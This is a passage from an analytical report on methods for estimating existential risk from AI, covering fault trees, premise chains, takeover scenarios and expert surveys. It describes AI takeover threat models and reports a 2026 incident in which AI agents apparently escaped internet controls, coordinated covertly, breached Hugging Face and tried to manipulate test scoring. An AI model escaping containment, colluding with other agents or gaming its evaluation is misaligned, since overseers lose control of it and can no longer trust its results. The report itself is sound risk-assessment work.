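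In general, if the individual probabilities stay fixed, positive correlation raises the probability that all of the conditions hold and lowers the probability that at least one does. Wrongly assuming independence therefore gives too low a probability at "and" gates and too high a probability at "or" gates. In a tree with both, the overall estimate can be too high or too low, and here the effect inside the first route is larger. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that safeguards, whose failures are often combined at an "and" gate, may fail together because several depend on the same institutions, infrastructure, information or technical assumptions.

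### Barrett and Baum's fault tree

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew a fault tree for one kind of disaster. People build a "seed" AI that can improve itself, it becomes or creates a superintelligence (an AI significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects), and this superintelligence gains the power to dominate the world and uses it to cause a global catastrophe. Six conditions must all hold:

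1. Self-improvement can produce a superintelligence.
2. People create a seed AI.
3. Containment fails.
4. Human attempts to make the AI's goals safe fail.
5. The AI does not make its own goals safe.
6. Nothing deters the superintelligence from acting unsafely.

This looks much like Carlsmith's chain, but the lower levels contain alternatives. A seed AI could be a new design, a software copy of a whole human brain, or the product of some other method. Copying a brain requires scanning it, translating the scan into digital form, and running the result as a simulation, so the tree has a chain inside a list inside a chain.

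Barrett and Baum assigned no probabilities, because they thought that doing so rigorously would take much more research. Their tree can't produce a risk estimate, but it shows how much the probability of failure depends on the choice of gate. They write that containment fails if limits on the AI's self-improvement fail *or* if people can't contain the resulting superintelligence, but their next sentence describes a case in which both happen. If each failure had an independent probability of 50%, the probability that containment fails would be 75% with "or" and 25% with "and" (own arithmetic). The "and" version seems right, since an AI that never becomes superintelligent doesn't need superintelligence containment.

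In another part of the tree, Barrett and Baum deliberately leave open whether a gate is "and" or "or". They list four kinds of safety measure that developers could build into a seed AI, including safe goals, goals that stay stable as the AI improves itself, and openness to correction. If any one of these would be enough, the built-in protection fails only when all four fail ("and"), but if all four are necessary, a single failure is enough ("or"). They mark this point "AND/OR?" and suggest giving each possibility a probability. If each measure had an independent 30% chance of failing, the protection would fail with a probability of 0.8% under "and" and 76% under "or". Someone who thought the two gates equally likely would say 38% (own arithmetic). Finding out which gate is correct would help much more than estimating the four chances of failure more precisely.

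The tree covers only AI that becomes superintelligent by improving itself, so it leaves out misuse by people and catastrophes from less capable systems. It also treats a loss of human control as harmless unless the superintelligence goes on to cause a catastrophe. Barrett and Baum call that assumption contestable and don't endorse it. Carlsmith thinks a permanent loss of power would very likely be a catastrophe in itself, so he would need a tree with a different top event.

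### Sotala's combinations

Sotala's *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* covers more kinds of AI takeover without drawing a tree. He considers many scenarios partly because critics can correctly object that any single one is too specific. His 2018 summary arranges the alternatives under five headings: how large an advantage the AI gains, how capable it must be before it turns against people, where its capability comes from, how it becomes free to act, and whether there is one AI or several. Choosing an option under each heading produces a scenario.

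In "the classic takeover", one AI rapidly improves itself, escapes and defeats humanity. In "the gradual takeover", companies and governments hand over more and more decisions to many AI systems because doing so is profitable. In "the wars of the desperate AIs", several fairly weak systems attack early. Each expects to fail but thinks its chances will get even worse if a stronger rival acts first.

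The table works roughly like a fault tree with an "and" gate between headings and an "or" gate under each one. It allows 324 combinations by this report's count, excluding the capability threshold, which is a sliding scale. These can't simply go into an "or" gate as 324 separate routes, because some make little sense and others overlap. For example, an AI could be skilled at both cyberwarfare and biological warfare.

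The scenarios can also affect one another. In the war of the desperate AIs, each system's presence gives the others a reason to attack sooner. Sotala adds that a catastrophe humanity survives could weaken institutions and make it harder for countries to cooperate, so that the next AI to escape control does more damage. An event tree can represent this by giving the second escape a higher probability of ending in existential catastrophe if the first has already happened. A fault tree in which the two escapes are independent would leave out this effect.

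### How the 2023 model joins conflicting arguments

In 2023, the Modelling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR) project turned Carlsmith's chain into an interactive model. Users can set their own probabilities with six sliders or load those of his reviewers, and the model multiplies them. Users can also combine the result with "outside view" arguments, which judge the danger by comparing it with other cases.

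The model includes five of these comparisons. One is a reason for concern: humans have displaced less intelligent species, so a more intelligent "second species" might displace us. Most of the others are reasons for doubt, such as the poor record of past predictions of catastrophe and the difficulty of forecasting technology decades ahead. Users rate from 0 to 1 how strongly such considerations support a catastrophe, and decide how much weight to give them relative to the chain. If the chain gives 5%, the outside view gives 1%, and the chain counts three times as much, ordinary weighted averaging gives 4%. Participants in a later workshop on the model recommended equal weights, which give 3% (own arithmetic).

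Averaging combines rival answers to the same question, at most one of which can be right, while an "or" gate combines separate routes to catastrophe, which can all be real. If two models of AI takeover give 5% and 35%, and we trust them equally, the average is 20%. If the 5% is instead the risk from misaligned AI and the 35% is the risk from misuse, the total risk is at least 35%, and about 38% if the two are independent.

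The builders also considered adding a model in which survival requires several things to go right, but the 2023 version contains only Carlsmith's chain in detail. They point out that uncertainty about the inputs has opposite effects on the median in the two kinds of model. In the earlier example with two premises at either 10% or 90%, the median risk was 9% and the mean was 25%. If the two premises are instead requirements for survival, the median risk is 91% and the mean is 75%. Setting every input to 50% would give the same means. Someone who looks only at the median may therefore think extra uncertainty makes the same world safer or more dangerous, depending on the form of the model.

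The workshop participants found that some of Carlsmith's premises combine very different futures. Even if alignment is hard, careful developers might have aligned systems that help defend against the misaligned ones. Disempowerment could be much less likely in that future than in one where every system is misaligned, but premise 5 allows only one probability for both. The participants also thought that the trillion dollars of damage in premise 4 did not fit well with a quiet takeover by manipulation and economic pressure. An event tree could give each of these futures its own branch, but someone would have to estimate the probability of every branch.

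### Recent proposals

Newer work tries to adapt *probabilistic risk assessment*, the family of methods used in the 1975 reactor study, to AI. Jackson and colleagues describe two such proposals. In one, by Anna Katariina Wisakanto and colleagues, assessors systematically review a system's capabilities, its knowledge, what it can access and the parts of society it might affect. They trace routes forward from the system to possible harms and backward from the harms to the system. They then place each risk in a broad band and record their assumptions. The broad bands avoid a false appearance of precision but make the total risk harder to calculate.

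The other proposal, by Malcolm Murray and colleagues (2025), does produce totals. It breaks each scenario into how often someone starts an attack, how likely the attack is to succeed at every step, and how much harm it does. Past data provide a baseline, and experts use AI systems' scores on relevant tests to estimate how much AI changes each part. For instance, if criminals attempt 100 attacks a year, 2% succeed and each success costs $5 million, the expected damage is $10 million a year. If AI raises the number of attempts to 150 and the success rate to 4%, the expected damage rises to $30 million (own example). The method represents uncertain inputs as ranges and runs many simulations to show how uncertain the result is.

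Another team has applied this method to cyberattacks, which happen often enough to provide some data. Nobody has a baseline rate for existential catastrophes, so applying the method to them would depend much more on expert opinion. Wisakanto and Murray are co-authors of the workshop paper that describes their proposals.

Sienicki and Sienicki reject calculating every kind of AI risk by multiplying the same factors, such as capability, autonomy and access to the outside world. The result would be zero whenever any factor was zero. But a terrorist can do great harm with an AI that has no autonomy, and a single action can have permanent effects even if the system then stops running. They therefore propose a different function for each of four routes: misaligned AI, misuse, organizational failure and competition between developers. They don't estimate any of the functions, and they leave open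 how to combine them because the routes overlap.

They do give an exact formula for a different division. Let E be an existential outcome, C a specified civilization-scale catastrophe, and Q the probability of avoiding every existential outcome if C happens. Then

P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E and not C).

In an example made up for this report, C has a probability of 10% and Q is 80%, so the first term is 2%. Existential outcomes without C have a probability of 3%, so the total is 5%. The second term includes futures in which people gradually and permanently lose their influence without any acute disaster. The two terms can't overlap, so adding them doesn't count any outcome twice, even though the same causes may contribute to both.

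The formula also shows why Q can be misleading by itself. In the example, C is 10%, and humanity avoids an existential outcome in 8 of those 10 percentage points. If a safety measure removed 5 of those 8 points and changed nothing else, C would fall to 5% and Q from 80% to 60%. Recovery after a catastrophe would look less likely, although the measure had only prevented catastrophes and the existential risk was still 5%.

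### How large a tree should be

Bates, who posts online as Froolow, challenged critics of conjunctive models to publish their own models. This is a reasonable request. A critic who thinks a chain gives too low a probability because it omits important routes should be able to name some and say roughly how likely they are, so that others can check those claims. But a critic doesn't need a rival model to identify an error. Dung's example of a standoff between AI systems is a good objection to the four survival stories even without a probability.

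It is unclear whether anyone can estimate all the inputs that a larger model needs. In Barrett and Baum's tree, the effect of encouraging safety research on goal safety alone requires 30 separate estimates, because the tree combines three approaches to the problem with five types of failure and two periods in which each could occur. Correlations between inputs require further estimates, and Jackson and colleagues note that a model with five inputs has 10 pairs that might be correlated, while one with ten inputs has 45. Most current models assume that the inputs are independent, which they consider rarely justified.

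Some researchers have proposed using *Bayesian networks*, diagrams in which the probability of each event depends on the events that influence it. These can represent common causes directly, but an event with ten yes-or-no causes may need 1,024 conditional probabilities (own arithmetic). Standard Bayesian networks also can't contain loops, such as a race that leads to unsafe systems, which intensify the race.

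Experts would have to guess many of these inputs. Tests of AI systems can show that a capability exists, but they are a poor measure of how likely someone is to use it or how much harm would follow. The final number also can't be checked against past AI catastrophes, as insurers can check a flood model against flood records. Workshop participants worried that added detail could create a false sense of accuracy. The choice of branches also involves judgment, and *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* describes the existing categories as "fairly subjective".

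Jackson and colleagues suggest building several models with different structures and comparing the results. Similar results would be somewhat reassuring, though less so if all the models relied on the same experts. If the results differed, the comparison could show which assumptions caused the difference. Two models might also give different estimates of the damage but the same answer about which safety measure would prevent more of it.

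A very small tree can be useful even without an estimate of the correlation between its routes. Bentham's Bulldog gave 2.6% for misaligned AI and 8% for misuse. If both figures refer to the same outcome, the chance that at least one route leads to it is between 8% and 10.6%, however much the routes overlap (own arithmetic). Estimating the correlation could therefore change the total by at most 2.6 percentage points. An error in the 8%, or an important route missing from the tree, could easily change it by more.

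## What each form offers for setting priorities and updating on evidence

Bentham's Bulldog's figures of 2.6% for misaligned AI and 8% for misuse aren't enough to show that a funder should work on misuse first, because they measure only how large each danger is. The funder also needs to know how much of each danger a given sum of money would remove. How that changes the total risk depends on whether the money makes one premise in a chain less likely to be true or closes one of several routes to catastrophe.

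### Weakening a premise and closing a route

In a premise chain, halving the probability of any one premise halves the total, as long as the other conditional probabilities stay fixed. Carlsmith's original estimate of 5.1% becomes 2.6% if alignment difficulty falls from 40% to 20%, and also if incentives fall from 80% to 40%. Which premise to work on therefore depends on what fraction of each probability people could remove and how much that would cost. If $100 million would cut the probability of alignment difficulty by a tenth when spent on research, or that of disempowerment by a quarter when spent on emergency planning, the research would lower the total by 0.5 percentage points and the planning by 1.3 (own arithmetic with invented costs).

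Thinking in percentage points can mislead in a premise chain, because the same change matters more for a less probable premise. Lowering a premise from 40% to 30% cuts the estimated risk by a quarter, while lowering one from 95% to 85% cuts it by about a tenth.

Lowering one premise's probability often changes the others. Alignment research might solve only the easy cases, leaving the ones in which people would find it harder to regain control. If alignment difficulty fell from 40% to 20% but disempowerment rose from 40% to 60% as a result, the total would be 3.9%, compared with 2.6% if disempowerment had stayed at 40%. A measure also lowers the total by less when another is already in place. Halving the probabilities of two premises reduces the total from 5.1% to 1.3%, but the second halving lowers it by only 1.3 points, half as much as the first (own arithmetic).

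The probability of each item matters much more for setting priorities when there are several routes to catastrophe than when there is a single chain of premises. Suppose three mutually exclusive routes have probabilities of 6%, 3% and 1%, for a total of 10%. Halving the largest lowers the total by 3 percentage points, while halving the smallest lowers it by half a point. Eliminating the largest route still leaves 4%, whereas reducing the probability of any one premise in a chain to zero would bring the chain's total to zero. A funder who wanted the risk below 2% would have to work on at least two of the three routes.

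The remaining risk is probably a little above 4%, because the futures saved from the first route could still end badly by one of the others. If those futures faced the same danger as the rest (4 in 94), the total would be about 4.3% (own arithmetic).

A risk list without numbers can't support any of these calculations. But it helps people avoid assuming that solving alignment would leave nothing to worry about, a mistake someone working from a single chain could easily make.

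### The share of risk that passes through a component

Reliability engineers have a standard way to measure how much of a total depends on one part of a system. They call it Fussell–Vesely importance. The Electric Power Research Institute's *CSA Tutorial* (2026) describes it as the fraction of the risk that includes a particular failure, and gives the formula

FV = (P_B − P_0) / P_B,

where P_B is the total at the current estimates and P_0 is the total if that failure never happened.

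For the three exclusive routes, the shares are 60%, 30% and 10%. For Carlsmith's chain on its own, every premise has a share of 100%, because the total drops to zero if any of them is false. The measure therefore can't rank the premises of a chain. Halving the probability of each premise in turn can't rank them either, since it always halves the total.

Shares become more useful when a model contains both a risk list and a premise chain. If Bentham's Bulldog's two routes, misuse and misalignment, concern the same outcome and never occur together, his total is 10.6%. Misuse then has a share of about 75%, and each of the five failures on the way to a misalignment catastrophe has a share of about 25% (own arithmetic). Like the contributions of risk factors, these shares can add up to more than 100% (here 200%), so a funder shouldn't divide a budget in proportion to them.

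The verbal description and the formula can also give different results when the component is a risk factor. In the earlier example, an AI race played a part in 10 of the 17 points of risk, or 59%, but ending it would remove only 7.5 points, or 44% (own arithmetic). The second figure is the relevant one for deciding whether to try to end the race.

In *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2000), a letter to the chairman of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards discusses using these measures to decide which parts of a reactor need special treatment. The committee warns that a group of components can be important even if none of its members is. Likewise, in a list of AI risks, ten routes to catastrophe at 0.5% each would all look minor beside a 5% route, yet together they would make up half of the total.

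The committee also warns that incomplete models distort the results. A premise with a 100% share in Carlsmith's chain drops to 50% if someone adds a separate route of the same size, although the premise itself hasn't changed. Cutoffs are another problem. One scheme in the letter puts a reactor component in the highest class if its share is above 10%, so a route with exactly 10% would just miss it. The committee preferred, where possible, to calculate how each option would change the overall risk. For AI, that means estimating the total risk with and without a proposed measure instead of ranking the parts of the model.

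### How 272 experts ranked 24 risks

Institutions that want to rank the entries on a list seldom have a model for calculating each entry's share of the risk, so they ask experts. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) recruited 272 experts from 37 countries to rate the 24 kinds of risk in the MIT repository's classification. The study used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see the group's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their answers. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

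Participants rated severity only for risks they knew about. For each one, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm it might cause over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths or losses of more than $100 billion. They did this once assuming that companies and governments carry on as they are, and again assuming that companies and governments make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks. The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity.

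| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Catastrophe by late 2030, business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

The order is not very firm. The first three risks are tied on severity, and the 95% interval for weapons and cyberattacks, 15.1% to 27.5%, includes the central estimates for dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics and power centralization. The order also depends on the question asked. Overreliance on AI ranked twentieth by severity but eighth when all the experts chose the three risks that concerned them most.

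For setting priorities, the difference between the two scenarios is more useful than the ranking by severity. On these figures, pragmatic efforts would remove more than half the chance of catastrophe from competitive dynamics, but only about two-fifths of the chance from weapons and cyberattacks (own arithmetic). This may not mean that competition is the more tractable problem, because Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description of the mitigations brief, and participants may have imagined very different policies. The researchers also point out that risks with high initial ratings had more room to fall. Nobody estimated what the policies would cost.

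A funder also can't add the percentages up. The five in the table total about 90%, and the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least 10% and the rest at least 5%, so the full list totals at least 210% (own arithmetic). The total can exceed 100% because several catastrophes could happen within five years and because the categories overlap. For example, an AI that helps somebody make a biological weapon could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. Saeri and colleagues say they did not assess the probability of at least one catastrophe, and that the catastrophes are likely to be correlated. Competitive dynamics also looks more like a risk factor than a route to catastrophe, so part of its 16.6% presumably comes from catastrophes that also count under other entries.

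These aren't estimates of existential risk, because a loss of $100 billion is a tenth of the damage in Carlsmith's fourth premise, which is itself far short of his final outcome. The panel may also have been more worried than most, since some participants nominated themselves and each rated the risks in their own specialty. Saeri and colleagues mention forecasting tournaments in which estimates for 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%, though for a catastrophe that kills at least 800 million people.

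The study still gives a number for each entry, which the lists it draws on do not. With mitigations, for example, AI misalignment falls from about 17% to 9%, while environmental harm and inequality stay above 10%. A reader who finds that implausible can dispute those specific ratings.

### Putting evidence into a premise chain

In a chain, evidence changes the total by changing the probability of particular premises. The simplest case is learning that a premise is true. If strategically aware AI systems arrived tomorrow and everyone could see strong incentives to build them, Carlsmith's first two premises would go from 65% and 80% to 100%. Holding his other original numbers fixed gives

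0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 9.9%.

The estimate nearly doubles without any news about alignment or about how people respond to accidents (own arithmetic).

Most evidence doesn't settle whether a premise is true. One way to update on it is to convert the premise's probability to odds, then multiply by how many times likelier the evidence is if the premise is true than if it is false. Carlsmith gives the premise about high-impact failures a probability of 65%, or odds of 65 to 35. If new evidence is twice as likely when that premise is true as when it is false, the odds become 130 to 35, or about 79%, and the product of all the premises' probabilities rises from 5.1% to 6.2%.

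The 9.9% assumes that the probabilities of the last four premises stay fixed, and there is good reason to doubt that they would. Carlsmith's first premise covers any arrival date up to 2070, so his 40% for alignment difficulty has to average over a breakthrough next year and one in 2069. Learning that the systems had already arrived would rule out the later dates. In explaining the 40%, he remarks that 50 years is a long time to make progress on controlling what AI systems aim for. If the systems come early, researchers won't have had most of that time.

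An invented split of Carlsmith's 65% shows how much this could matter. In this split, 15 percentage points are for arrival before 2035, with a 60% chance that alignment is much harder, and the other 50 are for later arrival, with a 34% chance. The average is Carlsmith's 40% if incentives are equally likely to be strong in both cases. But someone who learns that the systems have arrived early should use 60%, which raises the total from 9.9% to 14.8% (own arithmetic).

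Early arrival also leaves more years before the deadline in which a trillion-dollar failure could happen and grow. But people would learn what the systems are like. If the first ones followed their developers' intentions well, the probability assigned to alignment difficulty might fall to 25%, making the total 6.2% even with the first two premises certain.

### Why a list tends to grow

An author can respond to news by adding an entry to a risk list or an example to an existing entry. In the *International AI Safety Report*, an incident could also move a risk from the uncertain group to the documented one. But a list without probabilities has no rule for downgrading a risk. If researchers found a reliable way to detect deceptive AI systems, deception would still be possible, so it would probably stay on every list that now includes it.

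This becomes a problem if readers treat the list as a measure of danger. Probabilities have to satisfy

P(C) = P(E) × P(C|E) + P(not E) × P(C|not E),

where C is a catastrophe and E is some piece of evidence. Imagine someone who puts the risk at 5%, thinks there is a 40% chance of a serious AI accident next year, and would raise the estimate to 8% if it happened. The formula requires them to lower it to 3% if the year passes quietly, since 0.4 × 8% + 0.6 × 3% = 5%. If every accident adds an example to a list and a quiet year takes nothing away, a reader who judges the danger by the number of examples can only become more worried.

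Lists have an advantage when new evidence concerns a risk that a model leaves out. Carlsmith's chain covers only AI systems that seek power in unintended ways, so evidence about bioterrorism can't change his total probability. An author can quickly add bioterrorism to a list, before anyone knows how likely it is or what would have to go wrong first. Adding it to a numerical model requires another route to catastrophe with its own probabilities.

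### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents built by OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI had been testing its models' hacking abilities with reduced safeguards. Avcioglu (2026) reports in *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* that the agents got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet and coordinated with one another without human direction. The attack ran from July 11 to 13, and OpenAI noticed nothing suspicious until July 19.

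Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026) summarizes an investigation by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that about 1,200 agents had found a way to exchange messages and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. They were trying to manipulate how the test was scored. METR cautioned that the records were incomplete and that it had used other AI agents to help examine them.

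OpenAI paused training in September for the second time in three months, according to Condon (2026), *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*. The first pause followed the Hugging Face attack. The second followed another escape, in which a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. It lasted 11 days, until October 1, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

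Someone using Carlsmith's chain would have to decide which premises these events bear on. The directions below are judgments, and those in the middle rows are open to dispute.

| Premise | Direction | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Feasible by 2070 | Up | Agents planned and carried out a complicated attack without human direction |
| 2. Incentives | Slightly up | A leading company was already building such agents, and resumed after each pause |
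| 3. Alignment difficulty | Probably up | The models used means that their developers had not intended |
| 4. High-impact failures | Unclear | It depends on how well people respond to the warning |
| 5. Disempowerment | Little change | People regained control, but of systems far too weak to test this premise |
| 6. Catastrophe | None | The events say nothing about the value of a future without human control |

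On premise 3, OpenAI has moved toward the more worrying interpretation. OpenAI writes in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first understood the attack mainly as a security issue but now thinks the models resorted to "misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks". This is weaker evidence for the premise than that phrase suggests, because Carlsmith compares safe systems with unsafe ones that look attractive to deploy, and the model most responsible was an internal one that OpenAI had not released. A company that finds dangerous behavior during testing has some chance to correct it before deployment, which is one of Carlsmith's reasons for putting this premise no higher than 40%.

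The event also doesn't fit premise 4 well, because the model was internal and the premise concerns deployed systems. An AI that escapes during testing resembles accidental deployment, one of the cases Carlsmith leaves out of the six premises and covers by adding a percentage point or two to his estimate. Some of the evidence should therefore raise that addition instead of the probabilities of the premises.

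Even so, the aftermath of a warning shot probably matters most for premise 4. Carlsmith expected warning shots whether or not this premise was true, so a warning shot by itself is only mild evidence. In 2021 he couldn't know whether people would respond adequately.

The response has some merit. OpenAI itself called the breach a "warning shot". During the September pause, it had teams of agents try to escape from its research environments, and it fixed the weaknesses they found before resuming training. It has also told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). In November, California sued the company, so developers now have a legal reason to be careful as well as a reputational one.

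The case against is at least as strong. Reuters' *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* reports that agents had compromised two Hugging Face accounts and probed the site for weaknesses as early as May 13, nearly two months before the main attack. OpenAI has conceded that it should have acted sooner on some early signals. A second model reached the internet in September, after the company had promised stricter controls. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organization, found further vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, and they had not verified the company's repairs when it announced them. A more dangerous system might also require a much greater sacrifice than an 11-day pause.

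How a reader judges the response has a large effect on the total. In an invented example, a reader raises premises 1 and 2 to 90% each and premise 3 to 50%, and leaves 5 and 6 unchanged. If the reader finds the response encouraging and lowers premise 4 to 40%, the total is 6.2%. If the reader finds it feeble and raises premise 4 to 80%, the total is 12.3% (own arithmetic). Two people could agree about everything the agents did and still reach estimates that differ by a factor of two, because they disagree about how the people in charge responded.

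Fitting the event into a risk list would be simpler, though not entirely simple. It is a clear example of "loss of control", and also of a danger from interacting AI systems, which few of the frameworks in the MIT repository mention. The broader heading it belongs under depends on whose account of the cause one accepts. Hannes Cools, a social scientist quoted in WTOP News' *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (2026), objects to the idea that an AI went rogue at all, since switching off safeguards is "a human decision". California's attorney general, quoted in AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026), blames a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. OpenAI blames misalignment. In the terms of Hendrycks and colleagues, these three explanations correspond to organizational risks, an AI race and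 rogue AIs, respectively.

The list's author doesn't have to settle that argument or decide whether an unreleased model counts as deployed. But a list of dangers has no obvious place for the training pauses or the repairs. The author could mention them in the text under an entry, but the entry would look the same whether the pauses had made the next attack much less likely or had made no difference.

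Neither risk lists nor premise chains provide a way to estimate the rate of catastrophe from the attack. Hugging Face's own chief executive, Clément Delangue, said in November 2026 that he still considered the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI "close to zero". Exame notes that this is a personal assessment, and that measuring such failures can help people build protections but doesn't show how likely a future catastrophe is. Because Delangue's estimate is a single number, it is hard to tell which premise he would reject or what would change his mind.

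### Two groups looking for evidence that would change their minds

The Forecasting Research Institute studied that question in April and May 2023, in a project it reported as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. It brought together 11 people concerned about AI and 11 skeptics for an *adversarial collaboration*, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The concerned participants were all specialists, referred by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by the effective altruism community. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters and two were specialists. Over eight weeks, participants read, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

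Their main task was to look for *cruxes*. In this study, a crux was a question, usually one that would be answered by 2030, whose answer would change someone's estimate of the probability of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 as much as possible.

The groups barely converged. The concerned group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, while the skeptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many participants said the project's arguments didn't cause their changes. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap, since each group could summarize the other's arguments well.

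Concerned participants and skeptics had largely different best cruxes. Concerned participants would learn most from questions about alignment and alignment research, and skeptics from the development of lethal technologies and demonstrations that AI systems seek power in harmful ways. In Carlsmith's chain, the first group's cruxes bear on premise 3, and the second group's are closer to premises 4 and 5 (this mapping is not the institute's). The institute concluded that investigating one group's uncertainties would often fail to persuade the other. A funder who wants to narrow the disagreement therefore can't just pay for research on the most uncertain premise, because the two sides are uncertain about different premises.

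One question that mattered to both groups was whether METR or a similar organization would find by 2030 that AI had developed dangerous capabilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Such a finding would move the skeptics, who gave little weight to theoretical arguments but said they would respond to real demonstrations. Years of progress without one would reassure the concerned group. But the institute expected one of its strongest cruxes to close only about 5% of the gap between the groups, or 1.2 of the 22.7 percentage points that separated the median pair.

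The Hugging Face attack is at least the kind of demonstration the skeptics had asked for, though probably not everything they had in mind, since the agents were seeking a better test score and not lasting power over people. The institute has also shown why a single incident is unlikely to settle the matter. If both sides agreed that one observation would decide the question, they would mostly be arguing about how likely that observation was, and their original disagreement would probably have been smaller.

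Near-term economic effects and progress in many AI capabilities were weak cruxes, even though people argue about them a lot. Both groups thought powerful AI was likely by 2100. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by then, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. The groups disagreed about how soon AI would be far beyond humans in everything that matters, how often it would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

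The deadline mattered a lot. When the institute asked about a wider set of terrible outcomes over the next thousand years, including large falls in population or well-being, the median estimates were 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the skeptics. The concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the skeptics by 2450. A skeptic who learned this would happen within 20 years would have to revise much more than their expected date, for the same reason that early arrival affects the later premises of Carlsmith's chain.

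Concerned participants were also more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps, while skeptics doubted that such arguments help people predict the future. In the online discussion of the results, one commenter suggested that this difference might reflect the positions the two groups had to defend more than their habits of thought. Skeptics can point out that nothing like an AI catastrophe has ever happened, while anyone who expects a break with history has to explain how it would happen. Another commenter accepted this explanation but did not think it helped the concerned side, because long arguments about the future are usually wrong, whatever reason people have for making them.
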